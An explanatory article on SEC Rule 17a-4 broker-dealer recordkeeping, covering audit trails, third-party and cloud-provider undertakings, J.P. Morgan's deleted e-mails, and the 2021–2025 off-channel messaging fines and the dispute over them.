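A careful firm could solve much of this problem cheaply by copying each log entry into write-once storage as the system generates it, or by sending the entries to a server that different people run. An administrator would then need someone else's help to hide a change.

The rule requires a backup system or another form of redundancy so that records remain available if the main system fails. A backup that copies every change will also copy a dishonest one. The SIFMA addendum described a more useful arrangement, in which the backup keeps the old version and logs that the live record has changed. It also described systems in which not even administrators could delete a record before its expiry date. The SEC's text requires neither safeguard, and allows early deletion if the firm can still re-create the record.

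Firms also decide how closely to tie actions to people. If an administrator changes records by running a program, the log may show only the program's account, and the firm would need other records to identify who ran it. The trail does not have to show who read a record, and neither did the log that the SEC required in 1997. However, one of the definitions of "audit trail" that SIFMA quoted, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers who has accessed a system.

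### How many firms have switched

In 2022, the SEC expected 20 of the 854 broker-dealers with assets of at least $10 million to build a new audit-trail system, along with 80 of the 2,654 smaller ones. Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have published a count since. The SEC thought that most of the larger firms already had systems that met the new standard or could be adapted to it, and that most of the smaller ones would keep using write-once storage, microfilm or paper. The number of new systems would therefore be a poor measure of how many firms had switched.

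The forecast rests on weak cost figures:

| System | Cost to build | Annual cost | Origin of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write-once, large firm | $10 million | $1.2 million | SIFMA's 2017 petition |
| Audit trail, large firm | $1 million | $120,000 | SEC estimate |
| Audit trail, small firm | $100,000 | $12,000 | SEC estimate |

The SEC cited the 2018 addendum for its write-once cost figures, but they come from the 2017 petition and differ from the addendum's survey results. The SEC's figures for a large firm's audit-trail system are exactly a tenth of the write-once figures. It said industry feedback indicated substantially lower costs and cited the petition again, but the petition gives no price for an audit-trail system, so one-tenth looks like a round guess. Nobody commented on the estimates in the proposal. When the compliance consultancy National Regulatory Services complained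 about the cost of producing records in two formats, the SEC noted that the consultancy had supplied no data.

The amendments also made switching harder to track. Firms no longer have to notify their examining authority before they adopt an electronic system, so an examiner who wants to know which kind of storage a firm uses has to ask. The SEC estimated that about 433 broker-dealers a year had been filing the notice.

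## 1997 to 2026: who outside the firm can produce its records

Regulators need access to a firm's records, however well protected those records are. Rule 17a-4 therefore contains two undertakings, which are signed promises to provide that access, filed with a regulator. They are easy to confuse, partly because the same outside company may sign both.

Under paragraph (f)(3)(v), someone who can get into the firm's electronic recordkeeping system promises to download records for regulators if the firm fails to. Until 2023 this had to be an outsider, whom the rule now calls a designated third party. Paragraph (i) applies to outside record keepers, such as archive vendors and cloud providers, that hold a firm's records. In the paragraph's standard undertaking, the record keeper promises to let the SEC examine those records.

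| | Paragraph (f)(3)(v) | Paragraph (i), standard form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | A designated third party or, since 2023, a designated executive officer of the firm | The outside record keeper |
| Which records | Electronic records, whoever holds them | Whatever the record keeper holds, on paper, film or computer |
| When it applies | After the firm has failed to download a record and has had reasonable notice | At any time during business hours |
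| What the signatory does | Downloads the record in a readable or usable format | Permits examination and supplies hard copies |
| Who may ask | The SEC, self-regulatory organisations and state regulators | The SEC and its designees |
| Where the firm or record keeper files it | With the firm's examining authority | With the SEC |
| In the rule since | 1997 | 1977 |

As written, the promise in paragraph (i) is the stronger of the two, because the SEC can go directly to the record keeper without waiting for the firm to fail. FINRA can do the same for the firms it examines, because the SEC named examining authorities as its designees in 2022. The promise of hard copies is less useful when the records are several million e-mails.

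### When a firm fails to answer

Suppose a FINRA examiner asks a small broker-dealer for every message two of its traders exchanged in March. The firm must provide them immediately, but it replies that the employee who ran the archive has left and nobody else knows how to search it. This may be true, or the owner may not want the examiner to read the messages.

The examiner can then ask the designated third party for the messages. Once the firm has had reasonable notice, the third party logs in and downloads them in a form that a person can read or that common software can open. If the firm uses an audit-trail system, the examiner can also ask for the log of changes.

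The undertaking in the eCFR text doesn't define a failure, so it is unclear whether a firm that keeps postponing delivery of the messages has failed. It also doesn't specify how much notice is required or who must give it. The third party promises to take "reasonable steps" but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

Notice is fair to a firm that is just slow, but it also warns a dishonest one. Write-once storage should stop the firm from deleting the messages in the meantime, but not from cancelling the third party's password. Cancelling it would break the rule, because the firm must always have an undertaking on file from someone with access. But the examiner might not find out until the third party tried to log in.

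The examiner must also know what to ask for, because the third party downloads only the records a regulator requests. The promise is therefore most useful when a regulator already suspects that the firm is withholding a particular record.

### What the designated third party need not do

The rule defines a designated third party as an unaffiliated person who has access to the firm's electronic records and can provide them. The third party does not need its own copy. Before 2023, it promised to download records once someone had given it the storage medium, such as an optical disk, so a firm might have been able to delay the download by not handing over the disk. The SEC dropped that wording in 2022.

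Giving a third party access to records without a copy suits sensitive material, because each extra copy could leak. An AI developer could let a third party read the records of its tests for biological weapons risk without handing over the files. But if the firm loses a record, the third party loses access to it too.

Neither the definition nor the undertaking in the eCFR requires the third party to check that the records are complete or accurate, or to test occasionally whether its password still works. The undertaking also does not require it to tell anyone if the firm locks it out or asks it to stall. A third party that did nothing after signing would be in full compliance as long as it still had access and no regulator asked it for records.

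Some providers do more than sign. 17a-4, LLC, a company that offers this service, told the SEC that its real value to clients was in regular meetings with their compliance and IT staff about how the firm keeps its records, who has access to them and which legal holds apply. An outsider who asked such questions might have caught some of the e-mail failures that the SEC punished in 2002 and 2006. But the rule does not require the meetings, so a firm can presumably buy just the signature.

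### The SEC lets an executive sign instead

In 2021 the SEC proposed to drop the third-party requirement and have a senior officer of the firm sign the undertaking instead. Commenters on earlier rules for swap dealers had called the requirement outdated and said it needlessly exposed firms to data leaks and cyberattacks by giving an outsider access to their systems and client information. The worry is reasonable, because a login that opens all of a firm's records is worth stealing, and a company that holds such logins for many broker-dealers would be an attractive target.

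Other companies defended the use of a third party. NCC Group argued that it gives a firm a clear reason to cooperate, because regulators can get the records independently if the firm doesn't. RegEd, the compliance software company, suggested letting firms choose between an officer and a third party that also maintained their records. 17a-4, LLC had business to lose, but NCC's argument about incentives is good.

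The SEC kept both options. It said that some firms would prefer an internal arrangement for security reasons, while others would trust an outsider's security and might already use the same company to store records. This shows why firms would want a choice, but it doesn't address NCC's point, because a firm that expects to withhold records one day will choose the insider.

The insider, whom the rule calls a designated executive officer, must belong to senior management and be able to provide the records. The proposal would have required the officer to have the knowledge and credentials to do this without relying on anyone else at the firm. SIFMA objected that it was unrealistic to expect a senior person at a large firm to have every password and know everywhere records might be kept. Fidelity pointed out that a single officer might be on holiday or change jobs.

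The SEC therefore allowed the executive officer to appoint up to two designated officers, who act if the executive officer cannot, and up to three designated specialists, who have the technical access. The appointments must be in writing, and the delegates must all be employees who report to the executive officer, directly or through others. The executive officer remains responsible for the promise whatever the delegates do.

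The SEC accepted SIFMA's objection only in part. It replied that the officer should have information about every repository that holds the firm's required records, but need not memorize it all. The firm should have documents that identify these locations, and the officer can rely on them. This may be the most useful result of the change, because a regulator can ask one named executive where all the required records are.

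For ordinary problems, an executive may well be better than an outsider, because executives can order the IT department to drop other work and have a career to lose. They are much less useful if they are the ones withholding the records, or if the firm has collapsed and all six people have left.

In the same rulemaking, the SEC removed the 1997 option of placing file formats in escrow, which had been another way for outsiders to get access to a firm's records. Nobody commented on the proposed removal.

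### Record keepers and unpaid bills

The SEC wrote paragraph (i) for cases in which the outside company, not the firm, was the obstacle to getting records. In the 1970s some broker-dealers hired service bureaus, outside companies that prepared and kept their records. The SEC found that when a firm or its service provider ran into financial trouble, neither the firm nor the SEC could always get the records. For example, a bureau might refuse to release them until it was paid.

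The SEC adopted paragraph (i) in September 1977 to prevent this. Besides its promise to the SEC, the record keeper must acknowledge that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promise to surrender them promptly when the firm asks.

The problem came back in storage contracts. FINRA's staff warned that broker-dealers were signing ones that let the vendor delete their records, typically if the firm stopped paying. In 2022 the SEC said that any clause allowing a vendor to withhold, delete or discard required records for non-payment is inconsistent with the rule. If a vendor deletes required records too early, the broker-dealer has violated the rule and the vendor may be liable for causing or assisting the violation. The vendor's liability probably matters more, since a firm that can't pay its storage bill is unlikely to be able to pay a fine.

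### The narrower promise for cloud providers

Cloud storage did not fit the 1977 arrangement well. A traditional record keeper controls physical access to what it stores, but a cloud provider often holds encrypted files that only its customer can open. Amazon Web Services, Fidelity, SIFMA and others told the SEC that cloud providers therefore could not make the standard promise. The Committee of Annuity Insurers added that some providers refused to accept the liability.

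The SEC accepted only part of this argument. A cloud provider may be unable to read a file, but it runs the servers and can block access to them. The SEC therefore wrote a narrower promise that deals mainly with blocking.

The provider promises not to impede the SEC in examining, downloading or transferring the broker-dealer's records, and to help it do so "within its ability". It promises the same help to a trustee who liquidates the firm under the Securities Investor Protection Act of 1970. The provider only has to give the technical support it would normally give its customer, and does not have to produce copies. It also acknowledges that the records belong to the firm, and that the firm has told it that SEC rules apply to the records, that the firm has independent access to them, and that the firm consents to the provider keeping these promises.

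This promise is available only if the firm has independent access, meaning it can regularly reach the records, show them to the SEC and supply hard copies without any action by the provider.

| Arrangement | Promise the record keeper must make |
| --- | --- |
| The firm logs in remotely and opens the records itself | The narrower promise is enough |
| The provider must decrypt the records before the firm can open them | The standard promise |
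| The firm must ask the provider to send copies | The standard promise |
| The records are on paper or microfilm in someone else's building | The standard promise |

The rule on decryption exists because a provider that must decrypt the records before anyone can read them can keep them from both the firm and the SEC by doing nothing. A promise not to impede anyone would therefore be too weak. If the firm can decrypt the records itself, the SEC can get them through the firm.

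These undertakings work only if the firm cooperates. Suppose a broker-dealer stores all its records with a cloud provider, holds the only encryption keys and names its chief operating officer as the designated executive officer. The provider and the officer have both given the required undertakings. The firm's managers, including the chief operating officer, then refuse to produce a set of messages. The provider can still help the SEC download the files, but nobody outside the firm can decrypt them.

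Before 2023, the rule would have required at least one outsider with access to those records. A firm can now satisfy both paragraphs without any outsider who can produce a readable copy. The SEC can still punish the firm, which may be enough when the firm wants to stay in business.

### Forty-seven million deleted messages

Outside storage can also fail when nobody is trying to withhold records. On 22 June 2023 the SEC brought a settled case against J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase, over the deletion of about 47 million electronic communications. According to NYU Law's summary of the order, the communications came from about 8,700 mailboxes and covered 1 January to 23 April 2018. The firm was required to keep many of them.

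Global Relay's *SEC says JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million emails* traces the loss to a project JPMorgan began in 2016 to delete communications it no longer had to keep. An outside vendor ran the firm's archive. According to a JD Supra summary of the order, the vendor had assured the firm in writing that its e-mails carried a code that would preserve them for the required 36 months. The firm's staff relied on this when they ran the deletions, but the vendor had not applied the code to the "Chase" e-mail domain, where only messages under a legal hold survived. NBC Chicago reported that the firm discovered the loss in October 2019.

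ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan to Pay $4M Over 47 Million Deleted Records* (2023) reports that the firm could not produce requested documents in eight SEC investigations and four other regulatory inquiries. The $4 million fine was about eight and a half cents per deleted message. Nobody can recover the messages, so nobody knows what they would have added.

The vendor made a bad mistake, and *Mail disorder* (Hampshire, 2023) adds that the vendor had separately assured FINRA that its storage complied with the rule. But the firm's own staff ran the deletions, trusting a written assurance that they could have tested by trying to delete a dummy message in each domain. Global Relay, itself an archive vendor, reports that J.P. Morgan later applied its own 36-month code and barred deletions within that period, so the firm seems to have stopped relying on the vendor's word.

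Neither undertaking would have helped here, because a signatory can produce only records that still exist. The rule at the time also required the firm to store a duplicate copy separately, yet the messages could not be recovered. An outsider could have supplied them if it had held its own copy that the firm could not delete, but the rule has never required this.

### SIFMA's case against paragraph (i)

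In October 2025 SIFMA asked the SEC to abolish paragraph (i). The request is in its letter *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), which is mostly about which messages firms must keep.

SIFMA argues that cloud providers make their storage more secure by designing it so that they cannot open customers' records. Some providers therefore refuse to sign the undertaking, and a broker-dealer must either give up the service or use it without fully complying with the rule. SIFMA also says that the SEC imposes no such requirement on any other type of firm it regulates, including investment advisers. This is wrong about security-based swap dealers that are not also broker-dealers. The SEC explained in 2022 that its recordkeeping rule for these dealers was modelled on Rule 17a-4 and requires the same undertaking. SIFMA considers the undertaking unnecessary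 because the SEC can compel the firm or its senior managers to produce documents, and says that the SEC has "rarely—if ever" used an outside provider to get them.

The argument about cloud providers is weaker than it was before 2023, because providers that cannot open their customers' records can now sign a narrower undertaking. SIFMA doesn't mention this alternative in its argument, and describes the undertaking as a promise to surrender documents. Some providers may refuse to sign even the narrower version, but SIFMA doesn't say how many refuse or which version they object to.

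SIFMA's claim that the SEC has rarely used the promise is plausible, but SIFMA would not necessarily know, and it words the claim cautiously. Rare use could mean either that the promise is useless or that it works, since a vendor that has promised in writing to release records has less reason to withhold them in a fee dispute. SIFMA asks the SEC to review the provision's history and weigh its costs and benefits, which would be worth doing whatever the SEC then decides.

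SIFMA's argument is strongest when the broker-dealer is solvent and has managers whom the SEC can threaten. The SEC adopted paragraph (i) mainly for firms in financial trouble, and its 2022 reasons for keeping the paragraph still apply: whoever runs the servers can block access, and vendors were still writing contracts that let them delete records when a customer stopped paying. The narrower promise covers these cases and requires very little of a cloud provider. It would make more sense for the SEC to persuade providers to sign that promise than to abolish it.

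### A central store of orders

Under both undertakings, the records stay with the firm or its vendor until a regulator asks for them. For orders in shares and options, regulators also have the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that exchanges and broker-dealers report to, so the data has left the firm before any dispute begins. The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to plan it in 2012 because combining data from separate sources was slow and prone to error, and they reported it complete in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The system no longer holds investors' names and addresses, for privacy reasons, and its operators may now delete data older than three years to save money, according to RegAlert's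 *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the database itself. Exchanges and broker-dealers would report to the SEC or its designee, and Congress would pay, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The SEC would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, and the public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* had called for this change, citing the system's costs, governance and privacy risks. A broker-dealer cannot withhold an order that it has already reported, and an examiner can compare the report with the firm's own books. But the database is expensive and a tempting target for hackers, and it does not contain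 the messages in which traders discussed their orders.

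## 2021 to January 2025: the fines for unrecorded messages

The J.P. Morgan broker-dealer that deleted 47 million e-mails had already agreed to pay the SEC a much larger fine, $125 million, on 17 December 2021. Its staff had discussed business on their personal phones, and the SEC fined the firm for keeping none of those messages. The CFTC (2021) fined the firm and two affiliated companies another $75 million the same day. By January 2025 the SEC had penalised about a hundred other firms over off-channel communications, which are business messages sent by a means the firm does not record.

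### What J.P. Morgan's staff did

From at least January 2018 to November 2020, J.P. Morgan's employees often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal e-mail. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), this happened throughout the firm and nobody hid it. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the firm's messaging policy, did the same on their own phones.

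During those years the SEC sent the firm subpoenas and voluntary requests for documents in numerous investigations, and the firm often answered them without searching its employees' phones. It later acknowledged that it had deprived the SEC's staff of evidence for long periods, and sometimes permanently. Sanjay Wadhwa, the SEC's deputy director of enforcement, said that this had hindered several investigations and forced the staff to take extra steps. The SEC did not name the investigations in its announcement or describe what the missing messages might have added, so outsiders can't easily judge how much harm their absence did.

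An off-channel message, unlike a spoken remark, is written down. It may stay on a phone for years, and a regulator who knows whom to ask can still get it.

The CFTC's case against Goldman Sachs arose from an investigation into certain trading at the firm. In January 2021, during that investigation, CFTC staff learned that employees were using unapproved methods to discuss business. The staff subpoenaed four swaps traders directly and received hundreds of business messages. One senior trader had exchanged hundreds with subordinates and other colleagues. The CFTC also discovered the practice at several other institutions while investigating other matters.

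Asking individuals works only if they still have the messages and tell the truth about them. In February 2021 the CFTC sued a trader named Gorman, alleging that Gorman deleted messages from a personal device after its staff had asked for them to be preserved, and misled the staff about the deletion.

### Thirty people at a time

In September 2021, SEC staff began investigating whether other broker-dealers had the same problem. They could not read every employee's phone, so they asked each firm to collect messages from a sample of employees, including investment bankers and equity and debt traders.

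The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC* (2022) reports that all of the about 30 senior people sampled had sent or received off-channel messages between January 2018 and September 2021. At Barclays, the SEC also sampled about 30 people and found off-channel messages for nearly all of them. Each sample produced tens of thousands of messages about investment strategy, client meetings and "market color", which is informal news about who is trading and why.

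The 30 Goldman employees in the SEC's sample all used off-channel messages, but they were senior people, so the result is much weaker evidence about junior analysts than a random sample would have been. If only 90% of the staff used off-channel messages, the chance that all 30 people in a random sample did so would be about 4% (0.9^30). The same result from a random sample would therefore have meant that the true share was probably above 90%.

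The sampled messages also involved people outside the group of 30. One head of a Goldman trading desk texted with more than 90 business contacts, including junior members of trading desks. A desk head at Barclays texted with more than 29 colleagues. The SEC therefore had direct evidence about many people whose phones it had never asked for, and could fairly call the failure "firm-wide" in the sense that people at all levels took part.

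It is much harder to work out how much business moved off-channel. If 30 people exchanged 20,000 messages over those 45 months, each averaged only about 15 a month. But a few heavy users may account for most of the total, since one Goldman banker alone exchanged tens of thousands of texts, at least some of them about the firm's business. The SEC did not publish figures for each person or compare the total with the number of messages in the firm's archive, so the off-channel messages could have been 1% of Goldman's written business or a third of it.

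The samples also missed anything employees had deleted before the firm collected their messages. An employee who had deleted messages might have looked innocent unless a colleague in the sample had kept a copy of the conversation.

### How business bypassed a working archive

Goldman and Barclays monitored the messages that staff sent through approved channels and archived them when appropriate. The SEC did not accuse either firm of running a faulty archive. Both told employees not to use personal e-mail, chats or texting apps for business. Goldman required all employees to attest each year that they had complied, and Barclays trained its staff annually. Goldman also let employees use approved methods on their personal phones, so they could have sent recorded messages from those phones.

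A good archive can still miss the important part of a deal, as an invented example shows. On Monday a banker e-mails a client about a planned sale of shares, and the mail server copies the message into write-once storage. The client replies on WhatsApp and asks for a lower price. The banker texts a supervisor, who texts back "fine", and the banker tells the client on WhatsApp. On Friday the banker e-mails the client a summary of the agreed terms, which the archive also stores.

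Two years later, an examiner finds two intact e-mails with correct dates and a log that shows no alterations. The negotiation and the supervisor's approval are missing, and nothing in the archive refers to them. The examiner might wonder why the price changed between Monday and Friday, but could easily assume that the parties spoke by telephone.

The supervisor in this example should have stopped the banker but, having replied by text, cannot report the banker without admitting to the same violation. The SEC (2022) found that supervisors and senior executives had taken part in the violations at all 16 firms it charged that September. It criticised Goldman and Barclays for not following up to check whether supervisors were obeying the policy. An annual attestation is weak evidence if both the people who sign it and the people who collect it are breaking the policy.

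The SEC did not explain in its Goldman order why staff used these channels. They were already using them in January 2018, two years before the pandemic, so working from home cannot be the whole explanation. Convenience and clients' habits probably explain much of the use, and some staff may have wanted to avoid monitoring.

### A violation without a fraud

The SEC mainly charged the broker-dealers with failing to preserve communications relating to their "business as such", which Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep. It also charged them with failing to supervise their employees reasonably. The reasoning is that only the firm has the duty to keep the messages, but an employee who sends one where the firm cannot keep it helps the firm break the rule, so the firm should have had reasonable measures to prevent or detect this. In J.P. Morgan's case, the SEC added a charge under paragraph (j), which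 requires firms to produce records promptly.

The SEC did not have to prove that any message concealed a fraud, that a customer lost money, or that anyone meant to mislead a regulator. The violations were "wilful" only in the weak sense that the SEC had used in the 2002 e-mail cases. A written ban on texting was not a defence either, as Goldman and Barclays both had one and were still fined.

Requiring proof of fraud would make the firms that concealed the most the hardest to punish, because the proof might be in the missing messages. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, cited the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 as an example of traders breaking the law through unofficial channels. But a charge that doesn't depend on harm gives little guidance on the size of the fine, and later arguments showed that the scope of "business as such" was also open to dispute.

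The evidence of harm also became less specific. J.P. Morgan acknowledged that it had deprived the SEC of evidence. In September 2022 the SEC found only that the 16 firms had "likely" done so, and in August 2023 it made that finding about "certain of the firms".

The largest fines look more like a standard charge than a measure of what each firm did. J.P. Morgan, eight groups in September 2022 and Wells Fargo in August 2023 each paid the SEC $125 million, although they almost certainly did not lose the same number of messages. J.P. Morgan's fine was about 31 times what it paid for accidentally deleting 47 million e-mails. The SEC evidently regarded years of rule-breaking by senior staff as much worse than an accident, even one that may have destroyed more records.

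### The rounds and the totals

The SEC announced most of the settlements in groups. The table lists SEC and CFTC penalties separately, although the two agencies often settled with the same banks on the same day. A dash means there is no matching CFTC figure, though the CFTC may still have fined someone.

| Date | Firms in the SEC round | SEC penalties | CFTC penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $75 million |
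| 27 September 2022 | 16 | $1.11 billion | $711 million, from 11 institutions |
| May 2023 | 2 | $22.5 million | – |
| 8 August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | $260 million from four banks, plus a settlement with Wedbush |
| 29 September 2023 | 10 | $79 million | Settlement with Interactive Brokers |
| 9 February 2024 | 16 | $81.25 million | – |
| 14 August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million | Settlements with Toronto-Dominion, Cowen and Truist |
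| 24 September 2024 | 12 | $88.2 million | Settlement with Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce |
| 13 January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million | – |

The CFTC's figures for 2022 come from CFTC (2022). Its figures for August 2023 come from a summary on JD Supra, which put the agency's running total at more than $1 billion from 18 institutions. The SEC announced the two later rounds of 2024 in *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) and *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024), and the final round in *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025).

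The SEC counted affiliated companies separately, so the number of firms overstates the number of fines. For example, the 26 firms fined in August 2024 paid 18 penalties. The rounds also include investment advisers, which must keep communications under a separate, narrower rule covering the advice they give. Nine of the 12 firms fined in January 2025 were advisers, so Rule 17a-4 accounts for only part of the total.

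The SEC column adds up to about $2.25 billion, which fits the usual description of "over $2 billion". SIFMA gives a total of $2.2 billion. The sum at the end of September 2024 was $2.19 billion, so SIFMA may have left out the last round or rounded down. The ten fines of $125 million make up more than half of the total. The first four rounds add up to 30 firms and $1.55 billion, which is consistent with the 30 actions and over $1.5 billion that the SEC (2023) counted in August 2023.

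Other published totals combine SEC and CFTC penalties. One appears in the title of an October 2022 article from the law firm Haynes Boone, Addleman, Gottschall and Newman's *SEC and CFTC Send $2 Billion Message* (2022). The two agencies' penalties from the first two rounds add up to $2.02 billion, of which the SEC's share was $1.24 billion.

Individual SEC penalties in these rounds ranged from nothing to $125 million. Focused Wealth Management, an adviser, paid $325,000 in September 2024. A separate group of settlements that month under municipal securities rules totaled just over $1.3 million, with fines as low as $40,000, according to Seward & Kissel (2024). Bank of America's companies owed the largest combined penalties, $125 million to the SEC and $100 million to the CFTC.

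### Admissions and consultants

The SEC usually lets firms settle without admitting or denying its findings, as it did with the five firms in 2002. In these rounds, however, it required firms to admit the facts and acknowledge that they had broken the law. Gurbir Grewal, then its enforcement director, had suggested that his staff would seek admissions where the public interest called for "heightened accountability", according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SRZ Securities Enforcement Quarterly* (2022). The CFTC was slightly more lenient in September 2022, when it let Bank of America and Nomura neither admit nor deny certain findings.

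Most of the firms also had to hire a compliance consultant. Under the Goldman and Barclays orders, the firm chose and paid the consultant, but the SEC's staff could object to the choice and had to approve any dismissal. The firm had to give the consultant access to its files and employees. The consultant could not take other work from the firm for two years afterwards.

The consultant had to review the firm's policies, training and monitoring, and judge whether employees were likely to use any new recording technology. Their willingness to use it matters because an approved app is useless if bankers find it too slow and go back to WhatsApp. The consultant also examined who had broken the policy and why, and whether the firm had punished senior and junior people consistently.

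The firm could propose an alternative to a recommendation it disagreed with, but the consultant made the final decision. The consultant reported to the SEC as well as to the firm and returned for a second assessment a year later. For two years, Barclays also had to tell the SEC whenever it disciplined an employee over these policies. The reports stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot see which measures worked.

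These terms gave the outside consultant more to do than Rule 17a-4 gives a designated third party. The consultant looked for weaknesses without waiting for a request, but only after the SEC had caught the firm. Sixteen of the penalised firms asked for easier terms, partly because the terms were burdensome and partly because other firms had received lighter treatment. The SEC refused in April 2025, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off-Channel Communications*.

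### Did it pay to confess?

Missing messages are hard to find, so regulators benefit greatly when a firm reports itself. The SEC asked firms to do this from the start and set up an e-mail address for such reports in December 2021, but it did not say how much self-reporting would reduce a firm's fine.

The first results of self-reporting were discouraging. In May 2023 two broker-dealers that had reported themselves paid $15 million and $7.5 million, and both still had to keep a consultant for two years. Axelrod, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *The SEC's Recent Personal Device Settlements Shed Light on the Question*, compared the $7.5 million fine with the $10 million paid by a firm that apparently had not come forward. That firm, which must be Cantor Fitzgerald if the SEC's September 2022 list is complete, had a broker-dealer business nearly twice as large. Its senior leaders had taken part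 in the unrecorded messaging, and a sample of just over 20 people had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. At the firm that reported itself, a sample nearly twice as big had exchanged only "thousands", and the SEC found supervisors but no senior leaders among them.

If fines are proportional to firm size, a firm as small as the one that confessed would have paid about $5 million had it stayed silent. On that rough calculation, confessing made the fine larger. Two firms are too few to prove this, but a lawyer advising a third firm would certainly have noticed the larger fine.

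The difference became much clearer from September 2023:

| Round | Firms that reported themselves | Range for the other firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Perella Weinberg, $2.5 million | $8 million to $35 million |
| February 2024 | Huntington, $1.25 million | $8 million to $16.5 million |
| August 2024 | Truist, $5.5 million; Cetera, $4.5 million; Hilltop, $1.6 million | $400,000 to $50 million |
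| September 2024 | Canaccord, $1.25 million; Regions, $750,000; Qatalyst, nothing | $325,000 to $35 million |
| January 2025 | PJT Partners, $600,000 | Mostly $4 million to $12 million |

The September 2023 figures come from the SEC (2023), and the February 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Sixteen Firms to Pay More Than $81 Million Combined to Settle Charges* (2024). The January 2025 range comes from Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025), and NYU Law identifies PJT Partners as the firm that paid $600,000.

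The table doesn't show exactly how much self-reporting reduced a fine, because the SEC did not publish what each firm would otherwise have paid. Small firms also paid small fines without reporting themselves; Haitong and Alpaca each paid $400,000. The securities businesses of regional banks make a fairer comparison. Fifth Third and U.S. Bancorp each paid $8 million and Key paid $10 million, while Huntington, which reported itself, paid $1.25 million. These businesses differ in size and probably in what their employees did, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

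With those figures, a firm that cared only about the fine should confess if it thought the SEC had more than about a 16% chance of catching it ($1.25 million divided by $8 million). In practice, it would also have to consider the admission, the consultant and the risk that other regulators would follow.

Qatalyst Partners, which paid no fine, had also tried harder than most firms to prevent off-channel messages. According to Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024), in 2008 it told staff not to use unapproved methods, in 2017 it introduced a text-messaging system that could retain business messages, and in 2020 it required everyone to have a firm-issued device. Its senior leaders still sent off-channel messages, and the practice continued after the J.P. Morgan case. Qatalyst discovered this only when the SEC's other cases prompted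 it to investigate itself. Its experience suggests that firms need to check whether people use a recorded channel, even when it is convenient.

### Senvest and the messages that deleted themselves

In 2024 the SEC fined Senvest, an investment adviser, $6.5 million. Senvest's employees had exchanged thousands of business messages off-channel between January 2019 and December 2021, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and some had set their phones to delete messages automatically. Senvest had banned personal texting for business and provided approved platforms that kept messages, but it had never checked employees' phones for compliance.

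Because Senvest was an adviser, the SEC charged it under the advisers' recordkeeping rule instead of Rule 17a-4. The SEC also found that Senvest had violated the rules on compliance policies and codes of ethics, and had failed to supervise its staff. According to JD Supra, Senvest was answering inquiries and subpoenas for its employees' communications during the period when it was not recording the messages.

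Automatic deletion removes the fallback that regulators had at Goldman and Barclays, where many of the messages missing from the archive were still on phones. If both people in a conversation use the setting, there may soon be no copy left. Regulators can't tell from an empty phone whether the person who turned the setting on wanted to hide something or just save space.

Setting fines by the number of messages the SEC finds would also reward firms whose employees delete their texts. A firm whose employees keep all their texts can hand over evidence of tens of thousands of violations, while one whose employees delete them every month may have almost nothing to hand over. Larger fines for automatic deletion would reduce that advantage, but the SEC would first have to learn that someone had switched it on.

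## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over what must be kept

When the SEC settled with Qatalyst Partners without a fine on 24 September 2024, two of its five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, writing that "it does not appear that firms have an achievable path to compliance". Choe and Patrone (2026), lawyers at Milbank, report that the two were impressed by Qatalyst's efforts to solve the problem over at least sixteen years. Critics of the fines have since taken charge of the SEC. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, said of the campaign, "That's not how a regulator should have acted." But as of early December 2026, the rule had not changed.

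### The case against the fines

Peirce and Uyeda accepted that the SEC needs firms' messages for its investigations, but they objected to the standard it applied. The SEC faulted Qatalyst for monitoring that did not ensure its policies were "always being followed". As Morgan Lewis points out, this seems to require perfection, and the SEC did not explain what else Qatalyst should have done.

No firm of reasonable size can comply perfectly. Suppose a broker-dealer has 1,000 employees, each with only a 1% chance of sending an unrecorded business message in a given year. About ten will probably send one, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 23,000 (0.99^1000). To catch those ten, the firm would have to search personal phones full of private conversations, which is why the two commissioners also asked for an approach that respects privacy.

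The critics also say that firms can't tell which messages to keep. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 and that the SEC has never defined it. CFTC Commissioner Mersinger also dissented, from a settlement with Piper Sandler, because she feared the case would suggest "that everything is a business record" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Piper Sandler*, 2024).

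The last complaint is that the fines were out of proportion to any harm. Peirce called the crackdown a "cash cow", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024), although the SEC does not keep the fines it collects. Atkins said in October 2025 that some recordkeeping cases had used more of the agency's resources than any harm to investors could justify. The SEC under Atkins has gone further and said the off-channel cases reflected a misinterpretation of the law, in a passage quoted in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) by the Investment Company Institute (ICI), a trade group for investment funds.

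### The case for the fines

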